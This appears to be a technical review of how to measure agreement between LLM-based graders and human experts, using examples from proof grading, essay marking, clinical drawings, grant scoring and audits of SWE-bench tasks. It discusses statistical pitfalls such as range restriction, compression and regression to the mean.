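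The study mainly aimed to compare grading scales. Across all 150 items, the ICC was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100, and the authors recommend the 0-to-5 scale. Its advantage over the 100-point scale is too small to rely on. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around 0.85 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because everyone scored the same items on each scale. The best scale also varied by benchmark, with 0 to 10 ahead on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 ahead on STS-B. A more useful result is that three benchmarks had an ICC below 0.6, despite the overall figure of 0.853. Pooling very different tasks widens the spread of scores, which raises the coefficient.

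### Six coefficients for one grader

*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) reports an unusually full set of figures for one automated grader. The grader scored answers to students' Python questions from 0 to 5 by comparing each with an expert's answer. An expert also scored 100 of these answers, all written by models.

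| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 55% |
| Agreement within one point | 92% |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.66 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.82 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.71 |

Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Someone could truthfully report either 92% or 55% for the same grader, depending on whether they wanted to promote or criticize it.

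None of the six figures shows how often the grader correctly decides whether an answer is good enough to show to a student. Its rubric treats 3 points as good enough and 2 points as not, so an error of one point can change the decision. The figures also leave out the mean signed error, which matters because the study's main finding compares average scores, 3.34 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.93 for the course's own teachers. All 100 answers in the check came from models, so it cannot show whether the grader is equally strict with answers written by teachers in a hurry. The researchers had also adjusted the grader's prompt to fit the same 100 expert scores, so its agreement with experts on new answers is probably lower.

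The choice of coefficients follows from the use of the score:

| Use of the score | What to report |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Spearman or Kendall correlation of system averages, and the signed error for each system |
| Reporting a level | Mean signed error |
| Accepting single solutions | Sensitivity and specificity at the pass mark, with the base rate |
| Training | Sensitivity and specificity, and agreement among solutions to the same problem |

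The last entry reflects the many training methods that generate several solutions to a problem and reward those that score above the group's average. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, therefore judged possible graders by how far their scores, taken relative to the group's average, were from human annotators' relative scores. This measure does not penalize a grader for scoring every solution to a problem 2 points too high, but it does penalize one for confusing the best solution with the second best.

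### Typical values and cut-offs

Studies in healthcare give a rough idea of what agreement values to expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models to grade medical text and other clinical output, and compiled the results of those that reported agreement with experts.

| Coefficient | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
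| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the gap between the medians does not show how far kappa usually falls below percent agreement. One study that reported both found agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The choice of expert judgement to compare against can affect the result even more than the choice of coefficient. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Correlations were lowest for counselling and other open-ended text, and agreement was generally higher where the rubric was specific.

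Many teams want a cut-off above which a grader counts as good enough. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) applied two cut-offs in turn to 54 models. Each model graded 1,994 answers to factual questions by comparing them with a reference answer, and three people graded the same answers. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. The second test used kappa, and 27 of the 36 passed. GPT-4o and GPT-5's chat model were among the nine that failed the second test.

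In the second test, the researchers calculated each model's average kappa with the three people. A model failed if this was more than one standard deviation below the average kappa among the people themselves, which was about 0.80. That standard deviation was calculated from only three pairs of people, and the researchers recalculated the comparison for each model, so the pass mark varied. One model failed with a kappa of 0.754 while another passed with 0.753. Under the usual statistical limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 models would have passed.

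*Judge's Verdict* concludes that correlation alone is not enough to validate a grader. The scorer that adds 2 points proves this in principle, but the study's own results hardly support it. The 27 models that passed both tests are also the 27 with the highest correlations, so a correlation cut-off of 0.825 would have selected the same ones. Because the task had only three possible human scores (0, 0.5 and 1), a grader probably had little room to rank answers much as humans did while scoring them far too high or too low. Calculating both coefficients is still sensible because it takes no real extra work and the next data set may be different.

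### Why averages agree better than single scores

A grader's error on a solution has a random part, such as misreading one step in one proof, and a shared part, such as being generous to every proof. Averaging over n solutions divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n but leaves the shared part unchanged.

Suppose a grader's random errors on single proofs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the expert scores are exact and have a standard deviation of 3 points. The solution-level correlation is then √(3² ÷ (3² + 2²)), or 0.83. Averaging each system's scores over 30 problems reduces the standard deviation of the error to 2 ÷ √30, or 0.37 points. If the systems' expert averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the system-level correlation is √(1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 0.37²)), or 0.97, even though the grader judges single proofs no more accurately than before.

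The correlation of 0.97 is high largely because the systems' averages are widely spread. If those averages had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same grader's correlation would be 0.63. Using more problems would reduce only the random errors. If the grader also consistently scored some systems too high and others too low, with these biases having a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its correlation on the closely matched systems could not exceed 0.51, however many problems were used.

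*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows both random and systematic error in proof graders. On 90 proofs with human grades, a single run of a small Nemotron model was unusable, with about eight grades far from the human ones. Averaging repeated runs brought it up to the quality of the published grading method it followed. Averaging would not have removed the difference between two larger graders. With the same rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same proofs 0.34 points more out of 7 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose grades were closer to the human ones. Grading one system with Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rival with Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore give the first an advantage of nearly five percentage points.

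Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The developers had evaluated its proofs with the system's own verifier and with a separate jury of models. Both gave credit for the proofs of problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each only one point. Averaging the two evaluations would not have corrected this mistake.

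Some benchmarks check their graders only on averages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score eight models' answers to 756 questions about laboratory work. Experts rescored about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. In each of five categories, the average automated score was within 1.4 percentage points of the experts' average. This is good evidence about Claude's overall level, but large errors on single answers could have cancelled out. The check also covered only Claude, so it cannot show whether the graders were equally lenient with all eight models. Claude led with 45.8%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41.9%, and a small difference in leniency could change gaps of that size.

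### The same problem set at both levels

Luong and colleagues tested automated grading of olympiad proofs both on single proofs and on each system's average score, and the results were very different. Half of their 60 problems are basic and half are advanced. Experts could give a proof any whole number of points from 0 to 7. The automated grader chose among four grades: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial progress (1) and incorrect (0).

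The correlations of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones came from 14 public models. The researchers also had expert grades on the advanced problems for 170 internal systems they had built while preparing for the 2025 olympiad, and there the correlation was 0.87. The researchers do not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that systems from one project were probably more alike than 14 models from different companies.

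On the 840 proofs from the 14 public models, the grader and the experts most often disagreed about whether a proof was incorrect or showed partial progress. These grades are one point apart, so a single such disagreement moves a system's average over 30 problems by 0.03 points. Averaging also reduces the effect of larger errors. In one geometry proof, a key lemma omitted the condition that a line segment has a fixed slope. The human grader took off one point for the gap, while the automated grader called the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it 0. That 6-point error moves an average over 30 problems by only 0.2 points.

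Another test of the same grader found errors at the other end of the scale. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes an AI system that improves its own code, reports that the grader marked 98 almost-correct proofs as correct and 27 as incorrect. Marking an almost-correct proof as correct is also an error of only one point, so it hardly affects an average, but it matters a great deal to somebody who needs a complete proof.

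For single proofs, Luong and colleagues assembled 1,000 expert-graded proofs of the advanced problems, split roughly equally among the four categories. Five models sorted the proofs into these categories. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% for guessing. The ranking again depended on the measure, as Gemini Deep Think was less accurate than o3, at 50.2%, but had a slightly smaller mean absolute error, at 18.4% of the scale against 20.2%. Even a perfect grader would have had an error of 3.9%, because the four permitted grades cannot express the scores in between.

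The researchers give two reasons why these results are so much worse than the correlations suggest. The correlation test averaged over 30 problems, and its grader had a reference solution and specific grading guidelines, while the models in the single-proof test saw only the problem and the proof. Both differences were present at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The balanced categories probably also made the single-proof test harder by guaranteeing many borderline proofs.

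Evidence on the second reason is mixed. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed better with human grades, especially on partial credit, when it first derived a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. When *QED-Nano* added a reference solution to its grader's prompt, accuracy fell slightly. The two results may be compatible. *QED-Nano* compared solutions only with others to the same problem, so its measure would not show any benefit from correcting a grader's general leniency on that problem. The effect of averaging is more certain because it follows from arithmetic.

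Averaging matters much less when the task is easy to grade. The short-answer grader from the same project reached 98.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.98 on single solutions without averaging.

### Telling close systems apart

A high system-level correlation can come mostly from a few systems that are easy to tell apart. On the advanced olympiad problems, experts gave 12 of the 14 public models less than 25% of the points. The other two got 37.6% and 65.7%, so a correlation across all 14 depends heavily on those two.

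People choosing a model usually want to compare similar ones, and the grader could rank these wrongly despite a correlation of 0.93 over all 14 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 all had expert scores between 17.6% and 20.5%. With 30 problems worth 7 points each, giving full marks to one proof that deserved none would raise a model's score by 3.3 percentage points, enough to move the last of these four to first place.

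Researchers in machine translation had the same problem years earlier. The 2019 edition of an annual comparison of automatic metrics found that their correlation with human judgement often fell sharply when only the best translation systems were included. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that one or two very weak systems could produce a high correlation even for a metric that was poor at separating the rest. They also pointed out that correlations over any handful of systems are unstable, so a fall among the best few does not prove that metrics are worse at judging good translations.

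A more informative approach is to list the pairs of systems that someone might really have to choose between, and count how often the scorer ranks them in the same order as the experts. Pairs that the experts cannot rank should be excluded or reported separately, since neither order is wrong.

### How certain the coefficient is

Every coefficient comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. The bootstrap is the simplest method for most of them. An analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the audited solutions, with replacement, so that some solutions appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the coefficient, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

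Drawing solutions one by one treats each as independent evidence. But solutions to the same problem often share a grading error, for instance because the reference solution is wrong or the guidelines omit a valid approach. The 840 olympiad proofs cover only 60 problems, with 14 proofs each. If the grader's errors on two proofs of the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the 840 proofs contain about as much information as 840 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.2), or 233, independent ones. An interval calculated without accounting for this correlation would be about half as wide as it should be.

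The remedy is to resample whole problems, keeping every solution to each problem drawn. Both kinds of bootstrap are worth running. Resampling solutions within each problem shows how much the coefficient might change with new attempts at the same problems, and resampling problems shows how much it might change on a new benchmark. If the second interval is much wider, the errors are concentrated in certain problems, and experts should grade solutions to new problems rather than more solutions to the old ones. For example, *QED-Nano* had 438 human-graded solutions from one source, but they covered only 22 problems.

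System-level correlations also depend on which systems were sampled. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.93 over 14 systems, and 0.83 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.87 over the 170 internal systems. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the approximation assumes independent systems without extreme outliers, and neither group meets that assumption. Even without this added uncertainty, the interval for the 14 systems includes 0.87. The two results are therefore no firm evidence that the proof grader did worse on the internal systems, and the lower correlation may be the better estimate of its performance.

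## Checking agreement at the bottom, middle and top of the scale

A coefficient describes the audit sample as a whole, but most decisions depend on one part of the scale. A pass mark mainly affects solutions close to it, and someone picking the best of 20 attempts cares only about the top. Nagl and colleagues therefore report a separate kappa for whether a legal answer passes.

### Correlation in a narrow range

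A scorer can be equally accurate everywhere and still correlate poorly with experts among solutions of similar quality. Let R be the correlation over all solutions, and let u be the standard deviation of expert scores in a narrower group divided by their standard deviation overall. The correlation within the group is then

r = Ru ÷ √(1 − R² + R²u²)

If the correlation over all solutions (R) is 0.80 and a narrower group has 40% of the original spread in expert scores, the correlation within that group (r) is 0.32 ÷ √(0.36 + 0.10), or about 0.47. With both sets of scores measured in standard deviations over all solutions, the part of the automated score that follows the expert score has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the scorer's error has one of 0.6. In the narrower group, the first figure falls to 0.32 while the error stays at 0.6, which is almost twice as large as the differences the scorer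 has to detect.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and they call this version of the formula Thorndike's Case 2. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the reverse form, which estimates the full correlation from an already filtered group. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and errors of the same size all along the scale. An audit should test those assumptions, so the result is best used as a baseline that shows how far the correlation would fall if the scorer were no worse in this group than elsewhere.

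Correlation falls within a band of similar solutions, so anyone choosing among them gets much less help from the scorer than an overall correlation of 0.80 suggests. But this fall also makes correlations within bands a poor way to find a scorer's weak spots. Suppose expert scores follow a bell curve and an analyst uses them to split the solutions into three equal-sized groups. A scorer with an overall correlation of 0.80 and errors of the same typical size across the scale would have a correlation of 0.58 in the bottom and top groups and 0.31 in the middle. It would appear to fail on average solutions, but only because the middle group covers the narrowest range of expert scores.

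*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) splits 64 emotional-support conversations into bands and finds that the grader and participants agree more in the upper half of the scale. The overall correlation was only 0.40, and with so few conversations in each band, chance could easily produce the difference between bands.

### Errors by score band

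The procedure is to divide the audited solutions into bands by expert score, with band edges at the scores where decisions are made, and to plot the mean signed error and mean absolute error for each band. Errors measured in points don't shrink or grow with the width of the band. A lenient scorer has positive signed errors in every band. A scorer that compresses the scale, using less of it than experts do, has positive signed errors at the bottom and negative ones at the top. If a band has large absolute errors but a mean signed error near zero, the scorer is erratic there but not consistently too high or too low.

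Each score band needs enough solutions to measure agreement within it. If errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a sample of 50 solutions can estimate a band's mean signed error to within about 0.6 points. Experts may therefore have to review a much larger share of the solutions with rare scores than of those with common scores.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) uses a quicker test for compression, which compares the standard deviations of the automated and expert scores. A smaller standard deviation for the automated scores suggests compression but doesn't show where on the scale it occurs. The test can also miss compression, because random errors in the automated scores widen their spread.

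*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) examined errors at each score in a clinical test where patients draw a clock face and clinicians score it from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). On 597 drawings, about 100 at each score, GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, compared with 91% for an image model trained on human scores. But GPT-5 gave the correct score to only 35% of the drawings that humans scored 0 and 22% of those they scored 5. It scored 57 of the 97 unrecognisable clocks as 1 and 60 of the 100 accurate ones as 4, and all 117 of these errors count as agreement within one point.

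The researchers tried two fixes. Showing GPT-5 five example drawings for each score raised its accuracy to 52% on the best drawings but only 41% on the worst. Removing medical words from the prompt, in case they were making the model cautious, cut its accuracy on the best drawings to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same problem more severely.

Any imperfect scorer would show some of this shift towards the centre, because when the correct score is at the end of the scale, any error has to be inwards. The trained image model faced the same limit, and 25.6% of its scores were wrong in the direction of the centre, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 does seem to avoid the ends, but much of the pattern isn't specific to it.

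Someone using a scorer sees only the automated score, so the analysis needs repeating with bands defined by that score. In the clock study, this gives a different result. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 drawings that deserved it and to two that deserved a 1, so its 0s were rare but reliable. It gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved it and to 26 that deserved a 4, so its top score was wrong more often than right. The researchers had balanced the drawings, so these proportions would change if accurate clocks were more or less common.

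An audit sample drawn evenly from the automated score bands needs weights here too. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), annotators labelled 168 AI-generated images, seven for each combination of system version and grader score. Omitting the weights would have distorted the grader's average error on one version by more than 0.38 points. With the weights, the grader's average score was only 0.067 points below the human average.

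### Weak proofs that score too high

*RefGrader* found that an automated grader failed at the bottom of the scale but worked well at the top. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read an olympiad problem and an AI-written proof, then gave a grade from 0 to 7 in a single pass. The researchers built the main test set from 385 proofs by 2025 models, randomly removing most of the proofs graded zero. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with human grades, but they were off by 2.3 points on average and came within one point of the human grade on only 32% of proofs. Giving every proof the most common grade would have come within one point on 56%.

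The grader scored proofs too high when humans had given them 0 to 4 points, and it almost never gave a score below 3. It was much more accurate on proofs that humans had given 5 or more. Its correlation with the human scores was still fairly high because most of the AI-written proofs were either nearly worthless or complete, and its scores separated those two groups.

The grader is therefore usable for deciding whether a proof is complete, but poor at awarding partial credit. This weakness matters most on problems current systems can't solve. If a system's proofs improved from 0 points to 2, the grader's scores would probably show no progress.

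Giving the model a similar reference solution reduced its average error only from 2.32 to 2.27 points. The error fell more when the model first broke the reference solution into steps and wrote a rubric dividing the 7 points among them. Versions of this method had average errors of 1.26 to 1.50 points, and agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.36 to between 0.67 and 0.73. On a second set of 90 proofs, averaging repeated single-pass grades did not consistently improve the grading.

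### Student essays and the pull towards the middle

Model-based graders of student essays tend to err at both ends of the scale. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study published in May 2026, compared AI marks with official marks for 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked each essay out of 100. The researchers tested 27 prompts per model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about how marks are usually spread, and how the model arrived at a mark. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then applied it to all the essays and combined the three models' marks in a weighted average.

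| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree band as human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are the five used in British universities, from First to Fail. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the differences between institutions. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where all the essays came from supervised exams, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all were coursework. A narrow range makes it easier to hit the right band, since most essays fall into only a few. But it should also have lowered the correlation at Cambridge, and Cambridge had the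 highest correlation of the three. Something else must have helped there, perhaps more uniform tasks or more consistent human marking.

On average, every model marked essays several points too low if humans had given them 75, and several points too high if humans had given them 50. AI and human marks matched on average in the upper 50s to low 60s, near the centre of each university's marks. OpRaise also calculated a compression score, where 1 means AI marks were as spread out as human ones. The score ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham ones. Some prompts told the model to correct for this bias towards the middle, but even the best-performing setups showed it.

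The study concludes that AI marking is least accurate where it matters most, at the boundary between a First and an Upper Second and at the boundary between pass and fail. A First begins at 70, so losing a few points from a mark of 75 can take a student out of the top class. The conclusion doesn't extend to the boundary between an Upper and a Lower Second, at 60, which is close to the crossover, where the models' average error is small.

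The models agreed with each other much better than with the human markers. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and the intraclass correlation among all three was 0.91, although all three chose the same degree band for only 56% of essays. Their agreement is only weak evidence of a shared fault, because three accurate markers would also agree with each other better than with noisy official marks. Stronger evidence is that the AI marks rose with essay length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, which had almost no relation to the human marks.

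### Noise that looks like compression

Errors in the expert scores can make an accurate grader look compressed. Suppose experts score work out of 100, with an average of 60, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.60. Some of the work that an expert scores at 80 is excellent, and some is merely good work that the expert happened to overrate. Underrated work rarely reaches 80, so the errors in this band don't cancel out. On average,

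true score = overall average + reliability × (expert score − overall average)

Work that experts score at 80, two standard deviations above the average, therefore has a true score of only 72, or 1.2 standard deviations above it. Work they score at 40 has a true score of 48. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A grader that gave every solution its exact true score would look 8 points too harsh at the top and 8 points too generous at the bottom. It would also fail the quicker test for compression, because the standard deviation of its scores would be √0.60, or 77%, of the experts'.

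Sorting by the automated score creates the opposite illusion. The highest automated scores include solutions that the scorer happened to overrate, so the scorer looks too generous at the top and too harsh at the bottom. *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) shows both illusions in 200 blood-pressure readings taken at the finger and the arm. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading.

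They advise plotting differences against the average of the two measurements, which gave a correlation of +0.17. This works well if both methods have similar amounts of random error, but a model-based grader is often much more consistent than an expert. For the grader that gives exact true scores, the apparent error would have a correlation of −0.63 with the expert score and −0.38 with the average of the two scores, when the correct value is zero.

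Using both ways of sorting can still settle some cases. Sorting by the automated score makes compression harder to find, so any that still appears is likely to be real. If the relationship is a straight line, compression appears in this sorting when the ratio of the standard deviations (automated divided by expert) is smaller than the correlation between the scores.

The same reasoning helps with OpRaise, which could not measure the noise in human marks directly because it compared each AI mark with a single official mark. The combined AI marks had a correlation of 0.65 with the Cambridge marks. If the models' errors were independent of the markers', the square root of the human marks' reliability must be at least 0.65, so an ideal marker's spread would be at least 65% of the human spread. Gemini's compression score of 0.47, read as a ratio of standard deviations, is below this minimum, so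 noise alone cannot explain it. Noise could explain Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham, because an ideal marker would get the same score if the human marks had a reliability of 0.67.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) report larger errors on 50 student bioscience essays. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant scored essays that a human marker had given 50 about 16 points higher, and essays given 80 about 13 points lower. Each essay had only one human marker, and the researchers deliberately included essays with unusually low and high marks, which brings in some marks that were extreme partly by chance.

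Noise in the human marks cannot explain the whole result. The models' marks rose by only 0.038 points for each extra point the human gave. An ideal marker's slope would equal the reliability of the human marks, so noise alone could produce a slope this low only if those marks were almost random. Compression probably isn't the whole explanation either. The slope equals the correlation between the model and human marks multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, so it also falls when models and humans disagree about which essays are better.

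### What a second expert adds

An analyst can separate the two causes by having a second expert score the same solutions independently. The analyst sorts the solutions into bands by the first expert's scores, then compares the grader's scores with the second expert's. The second expert's errors did not affect the sorting, so they average out within each band. The next table continues the example and adds a grader that halves every solution's true distance from the average.

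| | First expert gave 40 | First expert gave 60 | First expert gave 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert's average | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Grader giving exact true scores | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Grader halving true differences | 54 | 60 | 66 |

Compared with the first expert, both graders look compressed, with the accurate one off by 8 points at each end of the scale and the other by 14. Compared with the second expert, the accurate grader has no error and the other is off by 6 points, the part of its error caused by its own compression. The averages also show how strong that compression is, because the outer bands are 24 points apart in the second expert's scores and 12 in the compressed grader's, a factor of one half.

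This takes relatively few reviews. If a second expert reviewed 30 solutions in each outer band, the 6-point error would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 points either way. Swapping the two experts' roles and averaging the results makes fuller use of the same reviews.

The method assumes both experts use the scale the same way. If one is simply harsher, the analyst can first subtract the average difference between their scores. A habit that both experts share is harder to correct. Kay and colleagues note that human markers seldom give essays less than 30 or more than 70, and comparing two markers who both do this would not reveal it.

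A second-rater check can change a conclusion. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that 12 LLM judges scored student essays at the bottom of the scale an average of 62 points too high out of 1,000, and those at the top 216 points too low. But a second-rater check on four other essay sets confirmed this compression in only two.

### Applications that had already passed a filter

Range restriction and noisy expert scores both affect the results in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best of six open-weight models was Gemma 3 27B, whose scores the researchers averaged over ten differently worded prompts. The model received only the vision and approach sections, whereas reviewers had the full applications.

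On the reviewers' scale from 1 to 6, Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.35, depending on the funding call, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the reviewers' scores. Gemma's spread was therefore only 30% to 43% of the reviewers' spread. Noise in the reviewers' scores explains part of this gap. Individual reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24 with each other, which implies that the average of two to six reviewers has a reliability of 0.39 to 0.65. An ideal grader's scores would then have 62% to 81% of the reviewers' spread, so Gemma probably compressed its scores as well.

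Thelwall and colleagues judge the models only by rank correlation, because a funder can stretch or shift scores afterwards. Such rescaling would correct scores that were evenly squeezed into a narrow range, but it would not improve the ranking. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average and 0.17 with the funding panel's average. The panel members scored only the applications that reviewers had rated highly enough.

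The lower figure does not show that Gemma was worse at judging strong applications, because range restriction alone would reduce a correlation of 0.26 to 0.17 if the shortlist kept about 64% of the original spread. Panel members still had a correlation of 0.38 with each other on the same shortlist, so people could apparently find differences there. But some of that agreement must come from the reviewers' scores and comments, which panel members received before scoring. Gemma therefore looks weaker beside the panel than it would if panel members had scored independently.

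Thelwall and colleagues consider the correlations too weak for a model to replace experts on the final panel, but suggest that one might help identify the weakest applications for early rejection. A correlation across all applications is poor evidence for that use. A funder would need to know how many of the applications with the lowest automated scores got good scores from reviewers.

### From human work to generated solutions

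People produced the essays, clock drawings and grant applications, while AI systems wrote the proofs. The formulas for range restriction and regression to the mean apply to both, but a grader's errors may differ in size and direction, partly because the scores are distributed differently. Kay and colleagues report that students on the course typically got between 52 and 75, so few essays scored near either end of the scale. Most of the AI-written proofs scored at one end or the other, so errors there affect far more of the proof results than the essay results.

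Style could also matter. If graders reward long, fluent writing, as OpRaise found, weak generated solutions may benefit more than weak student essays, because AI systems usually write fluently even when they are wrong. That could explain the inflated grades for weak proofs, but none of these studies tested it.

In one study of generated code, a model-based grader's scores were more spread out than a human's. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examines models that tidy up code reconstructed from compiled software. One person and the grader each scored 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. They ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, but the grader's gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large as the person's. They disagreed almost entirely about the raw code. The study cannot show whether the grader's gap was too large or the person's too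 small, because it had only one human rater, who gave identical scores on just 25% of repeated ratings.

A correction that suits student essays could therefore make scores for generated solutions less accurate. Stretching scores away from the middle would help with the compressed essay marks. It would also lower some of the proof grader's inflated grades, but it would change high grades that were already about right. With the code grader, it would widen a gap that may already be too large.

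## Low scores: finding valid answers that were marked wrong

Anyone who finds a valid answer marked wrong needs to know why, because the cause determines the fix and how many other solutions are affected. A checker that cannot parse a common notation rejects correct answers throughout a benchmark, while a wrong reference solution affects only one task.

### Why scorers reject valid work

Answer matching usually marks a valid answer wrong because it is written in a different form from the reference. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from mathematics, such as "odd" where the reference answer is "any odd number of participants". Differences in wording caused the most false fails, followed by formatting and notation. Some examples are debatable. For instance, 1.3% is a correct answer where the reference answer is 1.27% only if the question didn't specify the precision.

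Tests can require details that the task never stated. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date picker in the web framework Django crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. The bug report's only request was to stop the crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A programmer could reasonably return the submitted values, as the date picker already did for other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the test. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, explain that such tests come from the original fix and were mostly written to confirm that specific fix.

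A correct but different method can fail for the same reason. In another Django task, a filter that joins pieces of text returned nothing if one piece was "lazy", meaning Django works out its value only when needed. A solution can repair the filter itself or make lazy objects support addition. One test adds two lazy whole numbers, so it rejects a repair to the filter even though that repair solves the reported problem. The proof grader of Luong and colleagues also rejected valid but unconventional proofs.

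Some tasks have many valid solutions but only one reference solution. For example, many different designs for a machine part can be light and strong enough, so a scorer that compares each design with a single reference will reject most valid designs. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,301 engineering tasks, instead checks whether a design meets the stated requirements. It uses reference solutions only to confirm that a task is solvable and to set the tolerances.

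The reference can also be wrong. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, describe a reference program whose timing contradicted a worked example in the task's instructions. They noticed only because three models produced identical logs that were all one step ahead of the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming tasks.

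### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu report that OpenAI had reviewed 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

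SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that require longer changes to real software projects. Leading models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited the tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. The agents could run the tests and read the project's code, which often clarifies vague instructions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing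 the filter's analysis, and referred disagreements for further investigation. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

| Fault | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions did not specify | False fail |
| Underspecified instructions omit requirements that nobody could reasonably infer | False fail |
| Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False fail |
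| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |

The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which incomplete work can pass. Engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit may have missed broken tasks, because nobody reviewed the 445 that the filter had not flagged. Reviewing a random sample of those would have shown roughly how many were broken. The reviewers also worked only on tasks already under suspicion, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

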